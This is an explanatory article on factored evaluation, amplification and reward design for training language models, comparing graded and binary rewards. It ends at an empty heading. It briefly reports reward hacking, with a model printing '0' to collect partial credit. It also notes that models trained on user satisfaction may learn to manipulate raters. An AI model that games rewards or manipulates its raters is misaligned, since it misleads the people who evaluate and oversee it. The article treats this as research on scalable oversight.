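# Factored evaluation: breaking up the judging of answers to produce graded rewards for training

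## How open-ended answers become a training signal

Factored evaluation is a way of judging answers that are too hard to assess as a whole. A person or a model settles smaller questions about the answer and combines the verdicts into a score. Developers can then train an AI model to earn high scores. The method addresses the general problem of training models on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

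Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the research non-profit Ought, opened a 2019 talk on this problem with the example of a patient deciding whether to get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One adviser says no because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits, while another says yes because the surgery will pay for itself and save time over ten years. The two answers look equally good to a patient with no medical knowledge.

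A simple program can't score open-ended answers, because it has nothing to compare them with. Scoring is easy when a correct answer exists. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) asks a language model to find a path through a graph and put its final answer in a box. A program then compares the contents of the box with the true path. Advice on eye surgery can't be scored this way, because the right answer depends on the patient's preferences as well as the medical facts, and two good answers might not share a single sentence.

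A hurried reader also struggles to judge an open-ended answer, such as an adviser's answer to a patient about surgery. The results of the surgery may take years to show, and even then somebody has to interpret them. The adviser's reasoning is also hard to check, because the patient went to an expert who knows more than they do. The reader is left with an overall impression, which is risky to reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and might track long-term benefit reasonably well. But a system trained hard to maximise it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

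OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, uses the term "training signal" for whatever shows how well a model is doing, so that it can learn. A program can supply the signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it by labelling images. Neither can supply it for the design of a city's transit system. The eye surgery question is probably less extreme, since a specialist could judge the advice well in an afternoon. But training needs many such judgments. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training methods were reused for ChatGPT, used 31,000 prompts.

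### Policy, reward and two ways to learn

The model under training is called the *policy*, which is a function that takes a situation and returns a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, $x$, and the usual approach treats the whole answer, $y$, as one action. The model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

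The *reward* is the single number that the training algorithm uses as its measure of how good one answer was. In the standard setup, a three-page answer gets one reward for all three pages.

In *imitation learning*, somebody supplies examples of good answers, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the next token of each example. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy generates its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Lambert, imitation teaches the model a specific response, while reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches it what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid. For the eye surgery question, imitation requires someone who can write good advice, while reinforcement learning only requires someone who can recognise it. Recognising good advice is easier than writing it,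 but can still be too hard, as it is for the patient.

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the parameters that make the average reward as large as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \, R(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Training draws prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, scores the policy's answers with $R$, and aims for a high average score.

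### The policy-gradient update

The basic algorithm for doing this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples an answer from the policy, obtains the reward, and then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where

- $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the parameters;
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step;
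- $r$ is the reward for the sampled answer;
- $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt;
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the log-probability of this answer rises fastest.

The update makes the answer more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below, so bad answers are useful too. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) gives nearly the same rule and contrasts it with a method that only imitates correct answers and learns nothing from wrong ones.

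Suppose the policy writes three answers to the eye surgery question, and they earn rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. One common baseline is the average reward of the *other* answers to the same prompt. The best answer then has a baseline of 0.35, so its $r - b$ is +0.45. The middle answer has a baseline of 0.5, so its $r - b$ is zero and it causes no change. The worst answer has a baseline of 0.65, so its $r - b$ is −0.45.

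The logarithm comes from taking the gradient of the average reward, which we need in order to increase that reward. The average reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of this sum is the average of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. An algorithm can estimate that average from a handful of samples, without listing every possible answer.

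Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias this estimate. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the baseline term vanishes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline reduces noise. Without it, the update would push all three answers in the example upwards, and the policy would learn that the first was better only from the relative size of the pushes. The argument requires that $b$ not depend on the answer it is applied to, so the example leaves each answer out of its own baseline. More recent algorithms add refinements, such as the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization, which stops rewarding changes that have already moved the policy too far in one round. Within that limit,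 Lambert describes it as roughly the same as the standard update.

The formula uses $r$ in the same way whether it came from a string comparison, a reader's quick glance or a week of work by a panel of doctors. It also applies that one number to the whole answer. If advice about surgery is right about the costs and wrong about the complications, plain REINFORCE applies the same $r - b$ to both parts, and the policy can learn which part was wrong only over many samples. The quality of training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the scoring, which is the hard part for open-ended questions.

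### Amplification and distillation

One proposal for improving training signals is to help the person who supplies them. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert $H$ and a model $X$, and write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the system in which $H$ works with several copies of $X$. Given a hard question, $H$ thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of $X$ answers it. After a number of rounds, $H$ puts together an answer to the original question. *Amplification* means making a stronger but slower system by letting a person or model consult many copies of a model on subquestions.

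OpenAI illustrates this with network security. No single person can manage every detail of defending a large computer network, but a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Repeated splitting produces tasks small enough for a person to do directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The scheme assumes that people can make such splits and that the results can be combined into a solution.

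The drawback is that if each helper consults two more, the number of helpers roughly doubles with every level. In a 2018 presentation, Ought described a way to avoid this by stopping after a single level and training a fast model to do what the small team does. Training a fast model to capture what a slower or larger system can do is called *distillation*. The fast model then takes the helpers' places in a new team of the same size, so each helper is now about as capable as the entire previous team. Distilling the new team produces the helpers for the next one, and the process repeats.

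At the start of this loop the model's answers are random, so the human does all the work, and the model learns to copy only the simplest answers. With the model's help on those, the human can answer slightly harder questions, which become the next training examples. The loop keeps working only if the amplified system, the human assisted by the model, stays slightly better than the model alone. Distillation also has to be faithful, because any flaw in the distilled model carries over into the next amplified system. Ought thought in 2018 that doing this in rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed then.

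There are two ways to distil the slow system into the fast model. With *imitation*, the slow system answers questions and the fast model learns to reproduce its answers. Christiano and colleagues used this method, but noted that the slow system could define a reward function instead. With *reward*, the fast model writes the answers and the slow system scores them. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William_S (2019) has the slow system answer the question "How good is answer X to Y?", and the fast model searches for the answer with the highest rating. The rating serves as the reward $r$ in the REINFORCE update.

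### Breaking up the task or breaking up the judging

The slow system breaks up the task when it has to produce an answer for imitation, and breaks up the judging when it has to judge an existing answer for reward. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls these *factored generation* and *factored evaluation*, and explains the difference with a small example.

For example, suppose the task is to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, a participant produces the list and can hand parts of the work to other people. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and says which is better. They can split up that judgement too, into questions such as whether "dog" appears in the sentence and whether it is a noun there.

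Ought argues that evaluating a solution is often easier than finding one, and gives the example of Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes far less effort than filling it in. This advantage can shrink when an answer might leave something out. A judge can quickly check that each word on a list of a sentence's nouns belongs there, but checking that none is missing means going through the sentence looking for nouns, which is most of the original task. Open-ended answers can have the same problem. A patient can look up each claim in the advice on eye surgery and still not notice that it never mentions a serious risk.

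A second difference, which matters more for training, is that factored generation shows what a good answer looks like but doesn't directly show how bad other answers are. Suppose the slow system's list is "dog, ball, garden", and the fast model can't match it exactly. It might write "dog, ball" or "dog, ball, garden, quickly". The slow system's list alone doesn't determine whether leaving out a noun is worse than adding an adverb. As Ought points out, some measure of distance from the demonstration is also necessary. Factored evaluation compares the flawed answers, so it yields a reward function directly.

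For the eye surgery question, Stuhlmüller suggests starting with questions the patient *can* evaluate, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, or which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. If one adviser says the posts discuss "appearance, cost, and risk of complications" and another says "fraud and cancer risk", the patient can read the posts and pick the better summary. Once the patient has trustworthy answers to questions like these, they can use them to judge a harder one: given how surgery and glasses compare on these factors, which should I choose? The hope is that good incentives on the small questions will lead, step by step, to good incentives on the question the patient couldn't judge at the start. This isn't guaranteed at any step, because someone has to pick the right subquestions and weigh the answers sensibly.

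Modern versions of this idea are called *rubric rewards* and *checklist rewards*. A judge, usually a language model, checks an answer against a list of specific criteria, and a fixed rule or the judge itself turns the results into the reward.

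## When graded rewards teach more than right-or-wrong ones

Suppose a judge checks some advice about eye surgery against six criteria and finds that it meets four. The judge could report a *graded reward* of 0.67, the share of criteria met, or a right-or-wrong (*binary*) reward of 0, because the advice doesn't meet all six. Binary rewards are usual for maths problems with one correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a special case of graded rewards, in which the list has only one criterion.

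A graded reward carries more information about each answer than a right-or-wrong one. Whether the policy learns more from it depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward, and on whether learning to give partly right answers helps the policy reach fully right ones.

### How a group of answers earns credit

Much recent training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge or program scores them all. Each answer then earns credit according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the formula as

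$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where

- $A_i$ is the credit for answer $i$, which researchers usually call its *advantage*;
- $r_i$ is the reward for that answer;
- $\mu$ is the average reward in the group;
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are;
- $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The credit replaces $r - b$ in the REINFORCE update. GRPO's average includes the answer itself, whereas the baseline in the earlier example left it out. With $N$ answers, this only multiplies every difference by $(N-1)/N$, so the best of the three eye surgery answers would get +0.30 instead of +0.45 before dividing by $\sigma$. That division matters more, because it rescales every group to the same spread.

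Now suppose the policy writes four answers to the eye surgery question, and they meet one, two, three and four of the six criteria, respectively. Their rewards average 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

| Criteria met | Graded reward | Distance from average | Credit from graded reward | Credit from binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | −0.25 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.45 | 0 |
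| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | +0.25 | +1.34 | 0 |

The graded reward makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely. Under the binary reward all four answers get 0, so each one equals the group average and the policy learns nothing. (The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which divides by $N-1$ where this one divides by $N$. The graded credits would then be ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

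Binary rewards work well once a group contains both right and wrong answers. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the group is right, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the credits as

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat{p}}{\hat{p}}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}}$$

When one answer in eight is right, it gets a credit of +2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. When four are right and four are wrong, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training therefore reinforces a rare right answer more strongly, which is useful if the policy ever produces one.

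### Groups that teach nothing

If the policy answers a prompt correctly 2% of the time and writes a group of eight answers, the chance that all eight are wrong is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. The policy learns nothing from a binary reward in those groups. It also learns nothing from about 85% of groups if it is right 98% of the time, because all eight answers are right. In general, if the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and writes $N$ answers per group, the chance of an uninformative group is $p^N + (1-p)^N$.

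Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how often all the answers in a group get the same reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with four answers per group. Of 800 groups in one training run, 55% were all wrong and 14.5% were all right, so the policy learned nothing from more than two-thirds of them.

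If every problem were equally hard, there would be far fewer uninformative groups. The untrained model solved about a quarter of the problems, and the formula gives 32% for $p = 0.25$. The actual share is higher because the problems vary in difficulty. For example, a policy that always solves one problem and never solves another has an average success rate of 50%. The formula gives 12.5% for that rate with groups of four, but every group is uninformative.

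One remedy is to sample more answers. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with standard GRPO credits, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% after 200 training steps with groups of four answers. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. But this approach takes a lot of compute for hard prompts. At a 2% success rate, a group needs 35 answers for a better-than-even chance of including a right one.

They also tried dropping the group average and giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes all of them less likely, which on average moves some probability towards right answers, provided the policy has some chance of producing one. Accuracy reached 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. So a binary reward can teach much more than it does under standard GRPO, and some of the apparent case for graded rewards is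 actually a case for assigning credit differently.

DAPO, a training method published by Yu and colleagues in 2025, keeps the group average but uses *dynamic sampling*. As Nie and colleagues describe it, the system filters out uninformative groups and samples again until it has mixed ones. Every group used in the update then provides a training signal, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. If every prompt had a 2% success rate and groups held eight answers, the system would generate about 54 answers for each useful group, and if the success rate were zero, it would never find one.

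### Learning before the first success

A graded reward can rank answers that all fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, work out how much ranking information a binary reward loses. Their judge splits a request for an image into $K$ yes-or-no sub-questions, and $q_k$ is the probability that an image satisfies exactly $k$ of them. If two images satisfy different numbers of sub-questions, the chance that a binary reward puts them in the right order is

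$$\frac{2\,q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

The numerator is the chance that exactly one of the two images is perfect, the only case where a binary reward gives them different scores. The denominator is the chance that the two images satisfy different numbers of sub-questions. Suppose there are three sub-questions, and 30% of images satisfy none, 40% satisfy one, 28% satisfy two and 2% satisfy all three. The binary reward then orders about 6% of unequal pairs correctly and scores the rest as ties. The graded reward orders all of them correctly, but only because the calculation defines quality as the number of sub-questions satisfied and assumes the judge never miscounts.

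Liu and colleagues then trained two image generators for 200 steps with each kind of reward. They used GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with the binary judge and to 0.77 with the graded one. FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.68 to 0.70 and 0.79, respectively.

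The two judges were separately trained models, so grading may not explain the whole difference. With another graded judge, which didn't use this breakdown into sub-questions, the two generators reached 0.73 and 0.74. This suggests that both the grading and the breakdown helped, though the judges differed in other ways. The benchmark also suits the method, since it tests much the same kind of detail as the sub-questions.

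Language models show a similar problem with rare successes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned to do it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. They argue that this limit applies only to sparse rewards, and that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. An accurate dense reward is hard to build, however. For a maths version of the experiment, they had a judge give partial credit for any of five key steps in the known solution to a single competition problem, and few real tasks come with such a list.

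Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested a harder case, in which the policy had no visible successes at all. They wrote programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, an old browser game about sorting robots, in a programming language that they invented for the purpose. Their starting model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. They then compared three ways of training it:

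- With a binary reward for passing every test, training stalled.
- With a graded reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped. It still passed every test less than 0.01% of the time.
- With the graded reward first and the binary reward afterwards, the model stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then improved suddenly and ended up solving nearly all the puzzles.

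The graded stage apparently raised the success rate just enough for the binary reward to find something to reinforce. Neither reward was enough alone.

### When partial credit points the wrong way

Li and colleagues tested graded rewards on ordinary programming problems, where the share of tests passed is easy to compute, and found no lasting benefit. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 answers per group and 768 training steps, and changed only the reward. In one comparison they replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that uses the leave-one-out baseline from the eye surgery example and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

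| Model and algorithm | Binary, 1 attempt | Share of tests, 1 attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Share of tests, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Most of the one-attempt differences are too small to mean much. With 16 attempts, the binary reward did better in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points. In the first comparison, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the version trained with the binary reward caught up. The two versions of that model agreed on 97% of the training problems, so partial credit hadn't taught the model to solve a new set of problems.

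The graded rewards carried enough information. Among groups with any differences in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct rewards. The problem was the direction of the updates. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed and made one small update using the graded rewards. The update barely increased the likelihood of a known correct program.

A program can pass many tests using a method that can't pass them all. In one problem, the task was to produce a grid in which each entry is the product of all the *other* entries. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and earned more credit than a program that took a better approach but contained a mistake. The graded reward therefore made the brute-force program more likely and the other less likely, even though the brute-force program needed a different method and the other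 needed only a small change.

To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had a language model compare each failed program with a correct one. In 57% of the 392 problems, at least one program with an unhelpful approach got positive credit while at least one that was close to correct got negative credit. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on the model's judgement of what counts as close, but the result is consistent with the weak updates they measured directly.

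Li and colleagues also tried the two-stage recipe, switching from graded to binary rewards after 256 steps. This gave 40.6% in one attempt, the same as the binary reward alone. The result most likely differs from the *Manufactoria* one because the model could already solve some of its training problems, so binary rewards were useful from the beginning and a warm-up added little.

Better-designed partial credit may still help. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that the raw share of tests passed, used alone, did worse than a binary reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Its own method, which adjusts credit for test difficulty and how the passes cluster, outperformed both. *RefineRL* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. A program that gets halfway through earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, so later tests are worth more than early ones.

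Grading open-ended answers can fail in the same way. Suppose the six criteria for the eye surgery advice have equal weight, and one of them is recognising that the patient's corneas are too thin for the operation. Advice that fails only this criterion scores 0.83, while advice that meets it but leaves out two minor points scores 0.67, so training would favour the dangerous advice.

Partial credit also gives the policy an easier target than a full solution. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write Lua programs, giving a reward of 1 for a full solution and 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but printed the wrong output. The model trained without this partial reward solved 24.8% of held-out problems, while two models trained with it solved 13.3% and 15.6%. Some of their programs ignored the problem and just printed "0". This is *reward hacking*, earning a higher reward without doing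 better at the task.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a reward of 0.2 as much credit as a reward of 1. If one program in a group of eight earns 0.2 and the rest earn 0, its credit is +2.65, the same as a full solution would get if it were the only success in the group.

A strict check prevents this, since printing "0" earns nothing unless 0 is the answer. Binary rewards can have loopholes too. Clay and colleagues rewarded any output that contained their film quotation, so they had to add a length penalty to stop models from rambling. But a designer has only one condition to get right, and a program can often check it exactly.

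### Small differences and the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a judge's noise. Suppose four pieces of advice are equally good, and a slightly inconsistent judge scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the credits are −1, +1, −1 and +1. These meaningless differences push the policy about as strongly as the real ones in the earlier table.

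Binary rewards largely avoid this problem when the check is reliable. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation of binary rewards is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it makes the scale vary between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with graded rewards in a recommendation task, where the reward for suggesting an item was the share of people who had named it. If one list in a group contained an item that only one person out of 40 had named, and the other lists contained nothing anyone had named, the first list received as much credit as it would have if all 40 people had named the item.

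In one run with this averaged reward, training became unstable after about 850 steps. Controlling the length of the lists fixed the problem in a run with another model. The paper describes the 40-fold magnification as a worst case, but the researchers still chose a binary reward for their final method, partly because its scale stays within fixed limits.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, drops the division. The credits for the four equally good pieces of advice shrink to ±0.005, while the answers that met between one and four criteria still get credits of up to ±0.25. Noise now has an effect in proportion to its size, but so do real differences, and the first signs of progress on a hard prompt may be small. Li and colleagues suggest that the division may explain why graded rewards sped up early learning under GRPO but hardly did so under RLOO. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation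 over the whole batch of prompts, so that tiny differences within one group don't turn into large credits.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A judge who can't decide whether to score an answer 0.70 or 0.71 may find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Ought's example of choosing between "dog" and "cat" uses this kind of comparison. But the training algorithm needs a number for each answer, so someone has to convert the comparisons into scores.

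The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose judges prefer advice A to advice B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, and solving the equation gives a score difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If they prefer B to C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Setting C's score to 0 puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. The model then predicts that judges would prefer A to C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, even though nobody has measured that comparison.

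Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that reads one answer and predicts its score. They adjust the network until answers people preferred tend to score higher than answers people rejected. The network can then score new answers without further comparisons.

Comparisons don't show whether any of the answers is good. Adding 10 to all three scores doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the best of three terrible answers can get the same score as the best of three excellent ones. The added constant doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group average. But GRPO will still reinforce the best of the terrible answers, and the scores don't show that all of them are bad.

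A single comparison also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. The distances on the scale come from how often judges disagree, so if every judge prefers A to B, the equation puts the two infinitely far apart. The model also gives each answer only one score. If judges usually prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues write that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

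Absolute scores avoid some of these problems, since a judge can give all four answers a low mark and only has to judge each answer once. But scores can be inconsistent, because two judges may mean different things by 7 out of 10. A judge who gives nearly everything a 7 also fails to record differences that a direct comparison might have revealed.

Breaking up the judgement helps here, because a question such as "Does the advice mention the risk of complications?" leaves less room for personal standards than a mark out of 10. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against can also help. Liu and colleagues trained an image model to draw solutions to puzzles, and it scored 85 on mazes when the judge could see the correct solution and 68 when the judge had to work it out.

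### Which tasks suit which reward

Binary rewards suit tasks that have a quick, reliable check and that the policy already completes some of the time. Maths problems with a single answer usually qualify, as do many programming problems. A program that is 90% correct may be useless to the person who asked for it. If many groups of sampled answers are uninformative because every answer in the group gets the same reward, the developer can sample more answers, use dynamic sampling or change the rule for assigning credit before turning to partial credit.

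A graded reward can get training started when the policy almost never succeeds. It works best when the intermediate steps really lead to the solution, as the key steps of a proof do. Switching to a binary reward later keeps training from stalling at partial success.

Open-ended questions usually need graded rewards throughout. Advice about eye surgery has no natural point at which it becomes correct, so a binary reward would need an arbitrary pass mark. If that mark is too high or too low, nearly all answers get the same reward and the policy has little to learn from. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the general trade-off that denser rewards allow faster learning but can miss the overall quality of an answer.

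A developer can also combine graded and right-or-wrong rewards. For example, any advice that recommends surgery to a patient whose corneas are too thin could receive a reward of zero, and all other advice could receive a reward equal to the share of the remaining criteria it meets.

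## 2016–2020: from imitating decomposed work to rewarding it

Christiano and colleagues used imitation for distillation in their 2018 experiments, but Christiano had long intended to use reinforcement learning for that step. In his early proposals, an agent learned to earn a judge's approval, and amplification made the judge stronger. Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers worked out what imitation couldn't do, and disagreed about whether any judge could stay reliable while an agent trained against it for a long time.

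### Maximising approval

Christiano imagined a human judge, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this *approval-directed* behaviour.

Hugh's ratings need more than two values. Suppose Arthur can either drive across a bridge or take a detour, and estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse. Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh has then rated a collapse as no worse than a few wasted minutes. If he gave an unnecessary detour 0.995 instead of 0, the detour's expected rating would be about 0.995, and Arthur would take it.

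The agent, Arthur, takes only actions that look good to both Arthur and the judge, Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano therefore wanted to strengthen the judge and the agent together.

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example of strengthening. A model can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water and how much sugar does. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

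Christiano then built a reward into the amplification loop. In each round, developers use the amplified system to define a reward and train a better agent to maximise it. Designing this reward, which he called *reward engineering*, can be difficult even when the judge is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent's task is to draw an original picture, and it copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only had to look at one picture, but a judge might have to search through every picture in existence to find the original. Developers could train the agent to point out similarities between its work and older pictures, but an agent that did so honestly would often lower its own rating.

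### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a similar scheme, *recursive reward modeling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modeling, an agent trains on a reward model learned from a user's feedback, which works only if the user can judge the agent's behaviour. For harder tasks, recursive reward modeling uses agents trained on simpler tasks to help the user judge the next agent.

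In the first step, the user trains agent $A_1$ without help. In step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$. For example, a user might train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, which are much easier than writing a novel. The user trains the assistants with reward modeling too.

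Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. The assistant helps evaluate what the new agent produces. The method assumes that evaluating an output is usually easier than producing it. This can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they argue that evaluation is again the easier task if the agent also has to explain its answer.

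They compare the scheme to statements in logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behaviour $x$ that satisfies the user's test $\varphi$, which corresponds to

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

With one assistant, the problem becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

Here $x$ could be advice about eye surgery and $y$ an objection to it. The adviser looks for advice that survives every objection, and the assistant looks for an objection that defeats the advice. The user only has to judge the advice and the objection together. Each further level adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for all", so the scheme could in principle cover very complex problems. But the analogy assumes that the agents find the best advice and objections, which training doesn't guarantee.

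The breakdown also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks the novel's pacing, for example, the author agent may sacrifice pacing to improve the plot summary or the grammar score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by one generation of assistants would cause larger ones in the next. If developers could keep those errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that every agent in the sequence was trustworthy.

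### Saunders's two updates

In February 2019, William Saunders (William_S) asked how distillation by reward compares with distillation by imitation. He let $M_1$ be the current model and $M_2$ its amplified version. For a question $Y$ with a set $D$ of allowed answers, the goal is to find the answer $X^*$ with the highest rating $R(X)$, which $M_2$ gives in response to "How good is answer $X$ to $Y$?"

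His imitation update first searches for a good answer and then copies it:

1. Ask $M_1$ for an answer, and call it $X^*$ for now.
2. Sample another answer $X$ from $D$ and have $M_2$ rate both.
3. If $X$ has the higher rating, make it the new $X^*$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of samples.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make the final $X^*$ more likely, using the gradient $\nabla p_M(X^*)$, where $p_M$ is the probability the model gives to an answer.

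The REINFORCE update skips the search and uses $M_2$'s rating of the model's own answer as the reward, without a baseline:

$$R(X)\,\nabla \log p_M(X)$$

The two updates are closely related. Averaged over the answers the model might write, the REINFORCE update is

$$\sum_X p_M(X)\,R(X)\,\nabla \log p_M(X) = \sum_X R(X)\,\nabla p_M(X)$$

If the reward is 1 for $X^*$ and 0 for every other answer, the right-hand side becomes $\nabla p_M(X^*)$, which is the imitation update. Copying the best answer is therefore equivalent, on average, to giving a binary reward for matching it. The ratings of the other answers affect which one the search selects, but the update doesn't reflect which of them came close.

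Saunders claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates lead to the same answer, the one that $M_2$ rates highest. With enough samples, the search will test every answer in a finite set and keep the best. REINFORCE increases the average rating, which is highest when the model always gives the top-rated answer.

Neither condition holds in practice. There are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters using only letters and spaces, so random sampling from $D$ would almost never find a readable sentence. REINFORCE samples from the model, which already produces readable sentences, but it can get stuck if the model almost never produces the best answer.

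Saunders expected a model to learn faster by imitation when human examples give it a good start, since it then needs to explore less. He expected REINFORCE to do better when the examples are poor or the model can't reproduce them exactly. He was most optimistic about systems that could use both.

### The Atari puzzle

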